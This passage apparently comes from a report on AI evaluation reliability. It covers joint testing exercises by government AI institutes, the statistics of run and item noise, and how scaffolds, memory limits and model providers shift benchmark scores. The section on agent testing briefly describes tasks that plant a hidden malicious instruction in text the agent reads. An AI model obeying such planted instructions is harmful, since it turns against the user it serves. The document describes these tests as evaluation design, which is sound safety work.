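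Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin themselves, using the same settings as Singapore but a slightly different computing environment. Japan reported that jailbreaking attacks succeeded in 63.7% of attempts against one model and 33% against the other. It did not compare these rates with Singapore's for the same prompts, and the overall findings do not compare the institutes' runs. Singapore had repeated some runs itself, three times in English and twice in Japanese, and Vij and colleagues call those runs sufficiently consistent but give no figures.

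The second part of the same exercise covered cybersecurity. The UK ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, in English and Korean, and on a French benchmark of 13,000 prompts, with ten attempts at each. The members agreed on the prompting beforehand and used one software framework, Inspect, which the UK institute had developed. They found that this saved much of the time the pilot had spent reconciling results. It also meant that only one institute ran the tests, so there were no results from different institutes to compare.

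### Agents, fraud and hacking

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe its design. The participants came from the same countries and the European Commission. Singapore led the work on fraud and on leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cybersecurity.

Singapore tested two models for fraud and leaks on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as a mailbox. Some tasks were openly malicious, and the agent passed only if it refused outright. Others were harmless but led the agent to a text with a hidden malicious instruction. To pass, the agent had to ignore that instruction without refusing the task. In a third group, the request was vague or risky in a way the user had not noticed.

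Averaged across the languages, one model passed about 46% of the tasks and the other about 23%. These figures reflect the ability to use tools as well as safety, because a vague or risky task also counted as failed when the agent could not operate the tools. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English broke down during execution. A more capable model could therefore get a better "safety" score without being any more careful. With 156 tasks, a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks.

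Two judge models disagreed with the human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, according to UK AISI's summary of the results, *International joint testing exercise*. That is much more than in the exercise on languages, although the models and tasks also differed. Sometimes the judge model misread the task, for example by classifying a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. The human graders also disagreed among themselves, and some were quicker than others to declare that a case could not be graded.

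France and South Korea each ran variations of Singapore's test. France tried a different model and a different prompt for the judge model. South Korea found that temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, made no significant difference. Neither country repeated Singapore's test unchanged, so their findings show how sensitive the results are to certain settings, but not whether another institute would have reproduced them.

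The cybersecurity part came closer to a real comparison because three members ran tests: the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms the AI Office's role. The three agreed on a baseline for two open models, with the same temperature, ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The tasks came from Cybench and from Intercode, an easier set of 79. Each institute then changed different settings. Comparing the three institutes' baseline scores would have measured reproducibility directly. But Seah and colleagues break down success rates by model and benchmark, and their final statistical model has terms for tokens, tools, prompts and temperature but none for the institute that ran the test.

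The choice of benchmark mattered most. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect, and doubling the token limit produced almost no additional successes. One of the two models did worse at higher temperatures. Seah and colleagues name Model E, but UK AISI names Model F in its summary, so one of them presumably swapped the labels. The models ran into bugs in the test environment on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. They could still have solved those tasks another way, but UK AISI concedes that the bugs may have made the success rates too low.

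### Singapore and Korea build the same test twice

Only two institutes took part in the most informative comparison since the pilot. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) describes a test that the institutes of Singapore and South Korea designed together and then built separately. The test checks whether agents leak data during ordinary office work, with no attacker involved. In one scenario, the agent has to send an outside company a summary of their last meeting without passing on an internal note about whether to sue that company.

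Each institute contributed six scenarios, and both ran all twelve ten times on each of three models. They used the same judge model and the same criteria for each task, which were mostly factual yes-or-no questions. Another copy of the judge model played the user. The institutes' software, their tools and the way the agent talked to the simulated user differed. Singapore used imitation or locally installed tools, and Korea used live or locally installed ones. Singapore stopped a run after 60 steps and Korea after 150 messages, though one step can produce several messages. The institutes kept these differences to see whether they would affect the findings.

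The table shows the percentage of runs in which an agent met every correctness criterion, and the percentage in which it also met every safety criterion.

| Scenarios and model | Fully correct: Singapore's run | Fully correct: Korea's run | Fully correct and safe: Singapore's run | Fully correct and safe: Korea's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's scenarios, Model A | 38.3 | 41.7 | 16.7 | 15.0 |
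| Singapore's scenarios, Model B | 58.3 | 35.0 | 58.3 | 35.0 |
| Singapore's scenarios, Model C | 50.0 | 43.3 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| Korea's scenarios, Model A | 71.4 | 70.0 | 21.4 | 20.0 |
| Korea's scenarios, Model B | 74.5 | 66.7 | 36.4 | 31.7 |
| Korea's scenarios, Model C | 65.4 | 50.0 | 19.2 | 18.3 |

On the combined measure, five of the six pairs are within five points of each other. Each percentage comes from about 60 runs, so the standard error of the difference between two percentages is roughly 7 to 9 points if the runs are independent, and the five small differences could be due to chance. The sixth pair, Model B's results on Singapore's scenarios, differs by 23 points, or about 2.6 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

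Model B handled data safely in nearly every one of those runs in both countries, so the whole gap comes from how often it completed the task correctly. It was the most capable of the three models on these scenarios in Singapore's environment and the least capable in Korea's. On the combined measure, however, both institutes ranked the three models in the same order for each set of scenarios, so, as with the banks and their borrowers, they agreed more on the order than on the scores. Under a rule that required an agent to be fully correct and safe in half its runs, Model B would have passed in Singapore and failed in Korea.

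Part of the disagreement comes from how the institutes counted stopped runs. On Korea's scenarios, Singapore stopped 17 runs at its limit and left them out of the percentages, while Korea recorded no such runs. If the stopped runs count as failures, Model C's share of fully correct runs in Singapore drops from 65.4% to 56.7%, and the gap to Korea's figure shrinks from 15 points to 7. Both institutes had written down the exclusion rule, but it affected only Singapore's results because the two institutes' limits worked differently.

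The safety percentages have a similar problem because the institutes left out criteria they could not judge, such as whether an email would have leaked anything when the agent never sent it. For Model C on Korea's scenarios, this removed 2.5% of the safety criteria in Singapore's run and 19.1% in Korea's. The model's two similar safety scores, 84.6% and 80.2%, therefore cover different sets of situations.

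Grading contributed less to the disagreement than it might have in earlier exercises. When people checked a tenth of the runs, they agreed with the judge model on 99.3% of individual criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. Agreement on whole runs was lower, at 91.7% for Singapore, because each run has many criteria. The simulated user was less reliable than the judge. In one flight-booking run, the agent reported that it could not find a confirmed reservation, and the simulated user invented one with flight numbers. Baek and colleagues concluded from the scores that results are difficult to reproduce with independently built software, even when both sides have tried to align their environments.

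### Compared with the banks' common portfolios

Of these exercises, only the pilot and the test by Singapore and Korea compared different institutes' scores for the same model on the same tasks.

| Exercise | Who ran the models | Scores by institute |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Published for GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0 |
| Languages, February 2025 | Singapore; Japan and Australia repeated one language each | Japan published some of its own, but not beside Singapore's |
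| Cybersecurity, February 2025 | UK | Only one institute ran the tests |
| Fraud and leaks, July 2025 | Singapore; France and Korea ran variations | No repetition of the same test |
| Cybersecurity, July 2025 | UK, Australia, EU AI Office | Main analysis by model and benchmark |
| Leaks by agents, June 2026 | Singapore, South Korea | Published for all three models |

The Network's members mostly divided the work, with one institute running the models and the others translating, grading or varying a setting. This let a few small teams cover ten languages, which they could not have done if every institute had run everything, and it suited their stated aim of improving methods. But it produced almost no information about how far one government's score would lie from another's. By contrast, when the Basel Committee compared banks' risk estimates, it had 32 banks assess the same borrowers, and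 the main result was the spread of their answers.

The banking exercises also expressed the disagreement as a percentage-point change in a bank's capital ratio, which is the unit that matters to a supervisor. Nobody can do this for AI scores until a rule attaches a consequence to them. European supervisors repeat their exercise every year, so they know that the spread has narrowed for some portfolios. The Network does not appear to have published another exercise since July 2025. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss best practices for automated evaluations, according to NIST. UK AISI (2026) refers readers to guidance that the members published in 2026.

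Disagreements between institutes about a model's score are easier to resolve than disagreements between banks about a borrower's credit risk. Banks may know different things about the same borrower, and it can take years of defaults to show which estimate was better. Two institutes, however, can load the same open model, run the same questions again the next day and read every answer. The three teams in the pilot needed less than two months to run their tests, notice that Singapore's mathematics score was too low and find out why. In a larger exercise, each institute could submit its scores before seeing the others', once with a prescribed setup and once with a setup of its own choice. The spread under the prescribed setup would measure mistakes and ambiguous instructions, and the additional spread under the free choice would measure differences in method.

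## Random variation in scores

Two institutes with identical setups would still rarely get exactly the same score, because chance affects a score in two ways. A model may answer the same item differently each time. The benchmark's writers could also have chosen a different, equally good set of items, which might have been a little easier or harder. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first prediction noise and the second data noise. This report uses the plainer names run noise and item noise.

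Repeating a test reveals run noise but not item noise, because the items stay the same each time. The tester has to estimate item noise from how much the model's performance varies across items.

### Sixty thousand attempts at 500 tasks

A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token and drawing one at random according to those probabilities. Lowering a setting called temperature makes the draw favour likely tokens more strongly. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the model should in theory produce the same text every time from the same prompt.

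In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between runs on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three open models with two scaffolds and two temperatures, zero and the setting each model's developer suggests. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst runs of the same combination were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart. With one of the scaffolds, Qwen3-32B scored between 21.4% and 26.4% at its suggested temperature and between 19.8% and 25.2% at temperature zero. Temperature zero did not reduce the variation between runs for any pairing of model and scaffold, and it increased the variation for some.

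The gap between the highest and lowest scores in ten runs is larger than the gap a regulator would usually see between two runs. The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points, so two single runs typically differ by one or two points, and by more than four only about one time in twenty. But many papers claim improvements of that size from a single run. The models in the study were weaker than today's best, and the variation between runs must shrink as scores approach 100%. In the middle of the scale, however, it was not much smaller at higher scores. Devstral-2, the strongest of the three models, solved about 64% of the tasks with one scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points at its usual temperature and 1.6 at zero.

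### Why temperature zero does not help

Computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A server handles many users' requests together, and the order in which it adds numbers depends on how many requests it has and how it divides the work. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks first, and the model then continues from a different text.

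An agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones, so a small difference between runs can grow. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same task at temperature zero that were identical for the first 93 tokens. The agent then planned to "search for" a piece of code in one run and to "check" the source code in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file, inserted its change in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task. For another model, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at the usual temperature and token 56 at zero, which is still very early in a long attempt.

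Lowering the temperature can also change the ability a test measures. DeepSWE-preview, the third model, solved 31.4% of the tasks at its usual temperature with one scaffold, but only 20.4% at zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature merely to get steadier results. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below becomes 0. This removes run noise, which the tester could have reduced by repeating runs, but it triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating runs does not reduce that variance.

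### Stable totals and unstable items

An average score can be steady while results on individual tasks vary a lot. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of an agent that used GPT-4 on a smaller version of the same benchmark. The scores averaged 17.9%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, but the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks in at least one run. With the other scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of its tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time.

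Scores that give partial credit can also vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use office software, one agent's score on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679, although the software started from the same state each time. The researchers chose this extreme case as an illustration. Variation on a single task matters for safety because a regulator may need to know whether a model can complete a certain attack, and one failed attempt is weak evidence that it cannot.

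Run noise is much smaller when the model only has to produce one short response. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) used 150 items from a benchmark in which a model must call the right software functions with the right arguments. They ran three commercially served models (two versions of Llama, and Gemini 3.5 Flash) ten times each at temperature zero. Depending on the model, one, three or four of the 150 items switched between right and wrong across runs (0.7%, 2.0% and 2.7%). The standard deviation of the difference between two runs' scores was 0.28, 0.91 and 1.1 points, respectively. They conclude that further repetition adds little on this kind of test. They did not test agents that work through many steps, where small differences have more time to grow.

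The audit also tried four rewordings of the prompt that kept its meaning. Each model's average score stayed within about two points, though the items it passed changed. Chen and colleagues report that rewording has 11 to 58 times the effect of rerunning, but this ratio is misleading because it divides a standard deviation for individual items by one for whole scores. Averaging over 150 items alone makes the standard deviation for whole scores about twelve times smaller (√150 = 12.2). If both figures refer to individual items, rewording has roughly one to five times the effect of rerunning.

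### The standard error and the threshold

When a tester runs a benchmark once and marks each item right or wrong, a simple formula covers run noise and item noise together. If the model solves a share p of n items, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, has 198 items. For a score of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 198) = 0.028, or 2.8 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 5.6 points, in each direction, from 74.4% to 85.6%. To halve the interval's width, a tester needs four times as many items.

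Suppose a rule requires a score of at least 80% on such a test. A model with a true rate of 78% should fail, but its score has a standard error of 2.9 points, so it passes about one time in four. A model with a true rate of 82% fails about as often. If a developer could run the test three times with fresh items and submit only the best result, the 78% model would pass more than half the time.

A regulator could require a safety margin. If the rule requires 168 correct answers, or about 85%, the 78% model passes only about one time in a hundred, but the 82% model, which should pass, passes only about one time in six. The regulator has to decide which mistake is worse. Using more items makes both mistakes less likely. With 1,200 items and the original threshold, the 78% model would pass about one time in twenty. According to Wang, however, the leading benchmarks for agents often have fewer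 than 1,000 items, and some have fewer than 100.

The formula assumes that the items are independent, which is often false. A reading test may ask many questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will get several of them wrong. Treating each passage as a cluster corrects for this. When Miller clustered the results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. It rose from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in each of ten languages.

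The Network's tests need the same correction, because its 156 agent tasks in nine languages are not 1,404 independent tasks. SQuAD 2.0 also groups its questions by passage, so if the US and UK institutes used the simple formula, the margins of 0.3 and 0.4 points they reported in the pilot are probably too small.

### More runs or more items

With K runs of each of n items, the variance of the average score is

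(V_items + V_runs / K) / n

V_items is the variance in the model's chance of success from one item to another, and V_runs is the average variance of its results on a single item. Only V_runs is divided by K, so extra runs reduce run noise but not item noise.

Miller considers a case where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. V_items is then 1/12 and V_runs is 1/6. Two runs per item cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. For a benchmark of 198 items, this gives the following standard errors, in percentage points.

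| Runs per item | For the score on these 198 items | For the score on all items of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.1 |

If a tester runs all 198 items ten times, the correct standard error for estimating the score on all items of this kind is 2.2 points. Entering n = 1,980 in the simple formula would incorrectly give 1.1 points.

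How much repetition helps depends on the model and the test. For Devstral-2's score of 63.5% on 500 tasks, the simple formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points, and the standard deviation between runs was 1.1. Run noise made up about a quarter of the variance, so even unlimited repetition would only reduce the standard error to about 1.9. For Qwen3-32B's average of 23.9%, run noise made up about half. These shares are approximate because each comes from only ten runs. For both models, an error bar that shows only the spread between runs, as some published ones do, is too narrow for a claim about general programming ability.

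### Comparing two models on the same items

A ranking depends on the difference between two scores. If the scores come from different items, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). If both models answered the same items, the tester can calculate the difference on each item and average those differences. This is a paired comparison, and it is usually more precise because an item that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. With r as the correlation between the two models' results across items, the standard error becomes

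SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Suppose model A solves 160 of 198 items and model B solves 144, a gap of eight percentage points. Without pairing, the 95% margin is 8.3 points, so the gap could be due to chance. Pairing the results item by item shows that both models solved 134 items and neither solved 28, so these 162 items do not favour either model. Of the other 36, A alone solved 26 and B alone solved 10, which would be an unusual split if the models were equally good. The correlation between the models' item results is about 0.5, which reduces the margin to 5.8 points and makes the gap statistically significant.

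Pairing and repeated runs work particularly well together. Wang considers models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. With one run each and no pairing, two such models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. Either pairing or averaging over many runs reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Pairing removes the variation in item difficulty that the models share, so most of the remaining variation is run noise, which averaging can remove.

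Wang examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that run noise is typically larger than item noise in paired comparisons. This is probably because developers train their models on similar data with similar methods, so the same questions are hard for different models. The data come only from tests with right and wrong answers, and models may not fail safety tests in equally similar ways.

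The number of runs that a comparison needs also depends on how small a difference it should detect. If s is the standard deviation between runs and d the true difference on a fixed set of items, each model needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

runs. The value 1.96 belongs to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With the median s of 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a difference of two points requires 9 runs per model and a difference of one point requires 36. Five runs, the number Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4.7, would detect about 2.7 points if that model varied equally.

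A regulator can pair scores only if it has the result for every item that both testers used. Developers' reports often contain only averages. Pairing also does not correct for differences in setup, such as a limit on answer length that only one laboratory applies.

Longer rankings are less certain than single comparisons. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) ranked eight models by how consistently they extracted the structure of a prompt, then repeatedly resampled the prompts and recomputed the ranking. The last model kept its place in 99% of the repetitions, but the top two kept theirs in only 68% and the middle four in 27 to 48%. The study could not identify the best model because it used only 22 prompts and tested the first-place model on only three of them.

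### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., February 2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on a benchmark's own items, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider population of similar items. The two columns of standard errors in the table above correspond to these two quantities. The best estimate of both may be the same number, say 80%, but its standard error reflects only run noise for benchmark accuracy, and both run noise and item noise for generalized accuracy.

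NIST's researchers tested 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, and the multilingual Global-MMLU Lite. They found that the usual calculation, the standard deviation of the results divided by √n, produces intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the test's own questions) because it includes the variation between questions. The intervals are valid for generalized accuracy (accuracy on similar questions), though running each question more times can narrow them. According to NIST, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In that case, one model is better on the test's questions, but the data do not establish that it would also be better on similar ones.

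To get narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues use generalized linear mixed models, a standard method in other fields that few AI testers use. A simple version expresses the chance p that an AI model solves an item as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

If an AI model has an ability of 1.5 and an item has a difficulty of 0.5, the right-hand side is 1 and p is 73%. If the item's difficulty is 2.5, the right-hand side is −1 and p is 27%. The method treats the items' difficulties as random draws from a distribution and estimates the spread of that distribution from the answers. It gains precision by making more assumptions, for instance about the distribution's shape. Testers can check some of these assumptions against the data, but two governments that want to exchange such estimates would have to agree on the statistical model as well as the test.

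The method also separates variation between questions from variation between runs. The tested models averaged about 83% on two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, one with questions about small tables of data and one about whether logical arguments are valid. Compared with the logic questions, the table questions gave more consistent results from run to run but differed more from one another. Repeating runs would therefore help more with the logic task, and adding questions would help more with the table task. The method's difficulty estimates can also raise doubts about the questions themselves. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the AI models.

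No statistical method can establish which population the items represent. Miller describes this population as hypothetical and unseen, and the calculation assumes that the items are drawn from it at random. In practice, writers choose questions that they can think of and mark easily. An interval for generalized accuracy therefore applies to other questions that the same writers might have produced in the same way. It may be a poor guide to how the model would perform on tasks from a malicious user.

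Using several benchmarks reduces the dependence on one group of writers. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed about 30,000 attempts on nine agent benchmarks. Their measure of reliability is the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

reliability = V_models / (V_models + V_error)

The projected reliability of a ranking of models across agent tasks in general is 0.44 if all the tasks come from one benchmark and 0.75 if the same number of tasks is spread over all nine. Adding even an unlimited number of tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of a benchmark's ranking by at most about 0.10, because most of the remaining uncertainty came from the small number of scaffolds.

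### Which quantity a regulator needs

A regulator describing what a model can do needs the model's generalized accuracy, and can usually tolerate a margin of error of five or six points. To rank models by ability, the regulator needs the difference in their generalized accuracy, and a paired comparison on shared items is the best way to estimate it.

For a threshold, the choice depends on what the rule is about. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test with a published list of questions, where the aim is that drivers know exactly those answers, so benchmark accuracy is the right quantity. A rule could likewise define its threshold as a score on a named set of items, and repeated runs would then remove almost all chance from the verdict. But if the threshold is meant to mark a dangerous ability, this precision is misleading. If the threshold is 80%, a model with a true rate of 78% may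 happen to suit the chosen items and score 81% on them. A hundred more runs on the same items would seem to confirm that the model is above the threshold, and only new items could reveal the error.

An authority deciding whether to accept a foreign score needs both quantities. It can check whether the foreign laboratory tests in the same way by running the same items itself and comparing benchmark accuracy. As in the Network's pilot, a gap well beyond run noise then points to a difference in setup. When the authority uses the score to judge the model's ability, it also has to account for item noise and for the usual spread between laboratories, which neither standard error includes.

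## How prompts, scaffolds, hardware and model access change a score

When two laboratories' scores for the same model differ by more than chance would explain, their setups must differ, perhaps in the prompt wording, the scaffold, the memory of the computer an agent works on, or the company that runs the model. Testers have measured most of these effects separately. Some are too small to distinguish from chance, while others shift scores across most of the scale.

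### Prompts and sampling settings

GPQA-Diamond is a simple benchmark in which the model answers science questions by picking one of four lettered options. Epoch AI looked at four public software packages that run it and found that each words the instruction differently. Two of the packages come from OpenAI. One tells the model to think step by step and sets the temperature to 0.5, while the other leaves out that instruction and sets the temperature to 1.0.

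Epoch AI then tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain, since repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much. This is only weak evidence that prompts don't matter, because with 198 questions a real effect of three or four points could easily go unnoticed.

Older models were more sensitive to the prompt, partly because they often ignored its formatting instructions. Epoch AI gives credit only for answers written as the word "Answer" followed by a letter. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs and open-mistral-7b averaged 13%, both below the 25% expected from random guessing. A model that guesses at random will score 15% if it gets the format wrong in 40% of its answers, so scores this low reflect formatting more than knowledge of science.

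### Scaffolds

A new scaffold can change an agent's prompt, sampling settings and tools at once. According to Epoch AI, changing the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from Moonshot AI. Two runs with the same scaffold typically differ by one or two points.

These are the largest differences that Epoch AI reports, and scores from two good scaffolds may be much closer. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes such a comparison. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR mostly uses two general-purpose scaffolds. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Triframe is more elaborate. Before each action, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several copies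 propose actions, and others rate the proposals.

Some readers suspected that METR's scaffolds made models look weaker than they were, since Anthropic and OpenAI had put far more work into their own programming products, Claude Code and Codex. METR therefore compared Claude Code with its own ReAct scaffold on Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with its Triframe scaffold on GPT-5. To judge the differences, it recomputed the time horizons on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code and ReAct were practically tied, with Claude Code ahead in 50.7% of the resamples. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe may be slightly better for GPT-5, but the difference is not statistically significant.

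The comparison covers only two models, and METR concedes that its adaptations of the two products were still rough. The scoring code at first rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. Raising Claude Code's budget from 8 to 32 million tokens barely changed the result, so a shortage of tokens does not seem to explain it. The products may also have been at a disadvantage because companies design them for work alongside a person, and METR's tasks run without one. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user.

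METR's result suggests that a tester with a decent scaffold is unlikely to get a large error just because the developer has a more elaborate one. A regulator who receives a score from an unknown scaffold cannot rely on this result, because that scaffold could be a poor one.

### What extra memory does to a test

In Terminal-Bench 2.0, agents complete tasks at a computer's command line. Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of processor time and memory, and the benchmark recommends how much of each to provide. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that when the company followed these recommendations, its scores did not match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

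The software that runs containers takes two memory settings, the amount it reserves and the limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so even a momentary peak in memory use ended the attempt. The service behind the official leaderboard let containers exceed that amount temporarily. The specification did not say how strictly to enforce the recommended amount, so both testers could fairly claim to have followed it.

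Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit at all. Infrastructure failures fell at every step, from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 0.5% without a limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher without a limit than under strict enforcement. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred.

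Increasing memory to three times the recommended amount cut the crash rate from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate changed by less than two points, which is within chance (p = 0.40). Most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway, because the agent was not heading towards a correct solution. Removing the limit altogether cut the crash rate by only another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4. Even if every attempt saved from a crash had succeeded, this would explain less than half of the rise.

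At first, extra memory corrects a flaw in the test by absorbing short peaks in memory use that are unrelated to the agent's approach. Beyond that point, it makes the test easier, because approaches that used to run out of memory now work. For example, one task requires a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on one another. Some AI models start by installing Python's usual data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of the solution. Other AI models program the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in functions, which needs little memory.

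The limit therefore affects whether a test favors agents that use few resources or agents that can make use of many. Anthropic considers both abilities legitimate to measure, but a score means little if the tester doesn't report the limit. The effect also depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, five times the usual memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, as expected for tasks that need less memory. Other Claude models showed effects in the same direction but of different sizes, and Anthropic did not rigorously test models from other companies.

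Memory is the only part of the infrastructure whose effect Anthropic measured. Anthropic also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because the service running the model responds more slowly when busy, but it did not quantify this. A developer can reserve machines for its tests, which outside evaluators cannot easily do.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the reserved memory and the memory limit, and choose them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the reserved amount meets this condition. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points until testers document and match their settings. The rule for choosing memory levels is weak when a tester runs few trials, because chance variation is then large and almost any limit will satisfy it. A regulator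 who adopted the rule would also have to set the largest acceptable difference and the number of trials.

Terminal-Bench applied the method in version 4.0. The maintainers ran the tasks with ample spare resources and chose settings that did not affect the results. They gave every task a time limit of eight hours, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. They count a change in resources as a new version and require fresh runs, because such a change can alter scores.

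The new limits still affect some models more than others. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its maximum output length, and the maintainers had not switched on a setting that allows longer outputs. The model used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. Gian Segato, who also wrote Anthropic's study, did the calibration experiments. Using the person who knows the method best makes sense, but a regulator relying on the benchmark would want someone without ties to a developer to repeat them.

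### The company that serves the model

Many providers sell access to the same open model. Epoch AI tested several open models on GPQA-Diamond, running each model four times through each provider and holding everything else constant. The provider affected every model's score, though by different amounts.

Token limits were among the causes. Several providers cut answers off before they reached the advertised limits. Others openly set limits too low for the test. On GPQA-Diamond, for example, gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens, so Epoch AI dropped the providers that offered less. Some providers returned empty or incomplete answers even though the model had not reached any limit.

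Other providers rejected requests when they received too many. Epoch AI retried each failed question up to three times and marked it wrong if every retry failed. If a provider fails to answer one question in twenty, a model that would have scored 80% gets 76%. Counting failed requests as wrong answers exaggerates the problem for testers who repeat them until they get an answer, as Epoch AI normally does for its published scores.

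Faults that produce no error message are more dangerous. Epoch AI reached Amazon's Bedrock service through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers. The setting for reasoning effort got lost on the way, so gpt-oss performed equally well at all three levels. A tester who ran only the highest level would have received a full set of answers and published the score under the wrong label.

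Providers served the new model GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. They tend to fix serving bugs over time, but evaluators want to test a model as soon as it appears. A score from release week may therefore be too low because of bugs that are fixed a month later.

The developer's own service is the natural reference for an open model's score. But Epoch AI notes that developers' services often offer weaker data security guarantees than other providers, so evaluators may be unwilling to send them secret questions. An institute whose questions are secret because they concern weapons has even more reason to avoid these services. It can run the model on its own machines, but then it has to choose the software and settings, which also affect the score.

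A company can offer several interfaces to the same model, and the choice of interface can change the score. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified when testers use its newer Responses API instead of its older interface, Chat Completions. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a difference of 23 points between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, where an agent deals with a simulated user. Both figures come from companies that benefit from the higher score, but independent evaluators do use the older interface. Epoch AI, for example, lists Chat Completions as its interface for OpenAI's models.

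### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

The most extreme known case involves ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games from ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation. The model receives no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it takes compared with people.

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same secret games with two scaffolds. Astra's best score was 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize published both results on the day the model launched. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the cost of the run at each level of reasoning effort.

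| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

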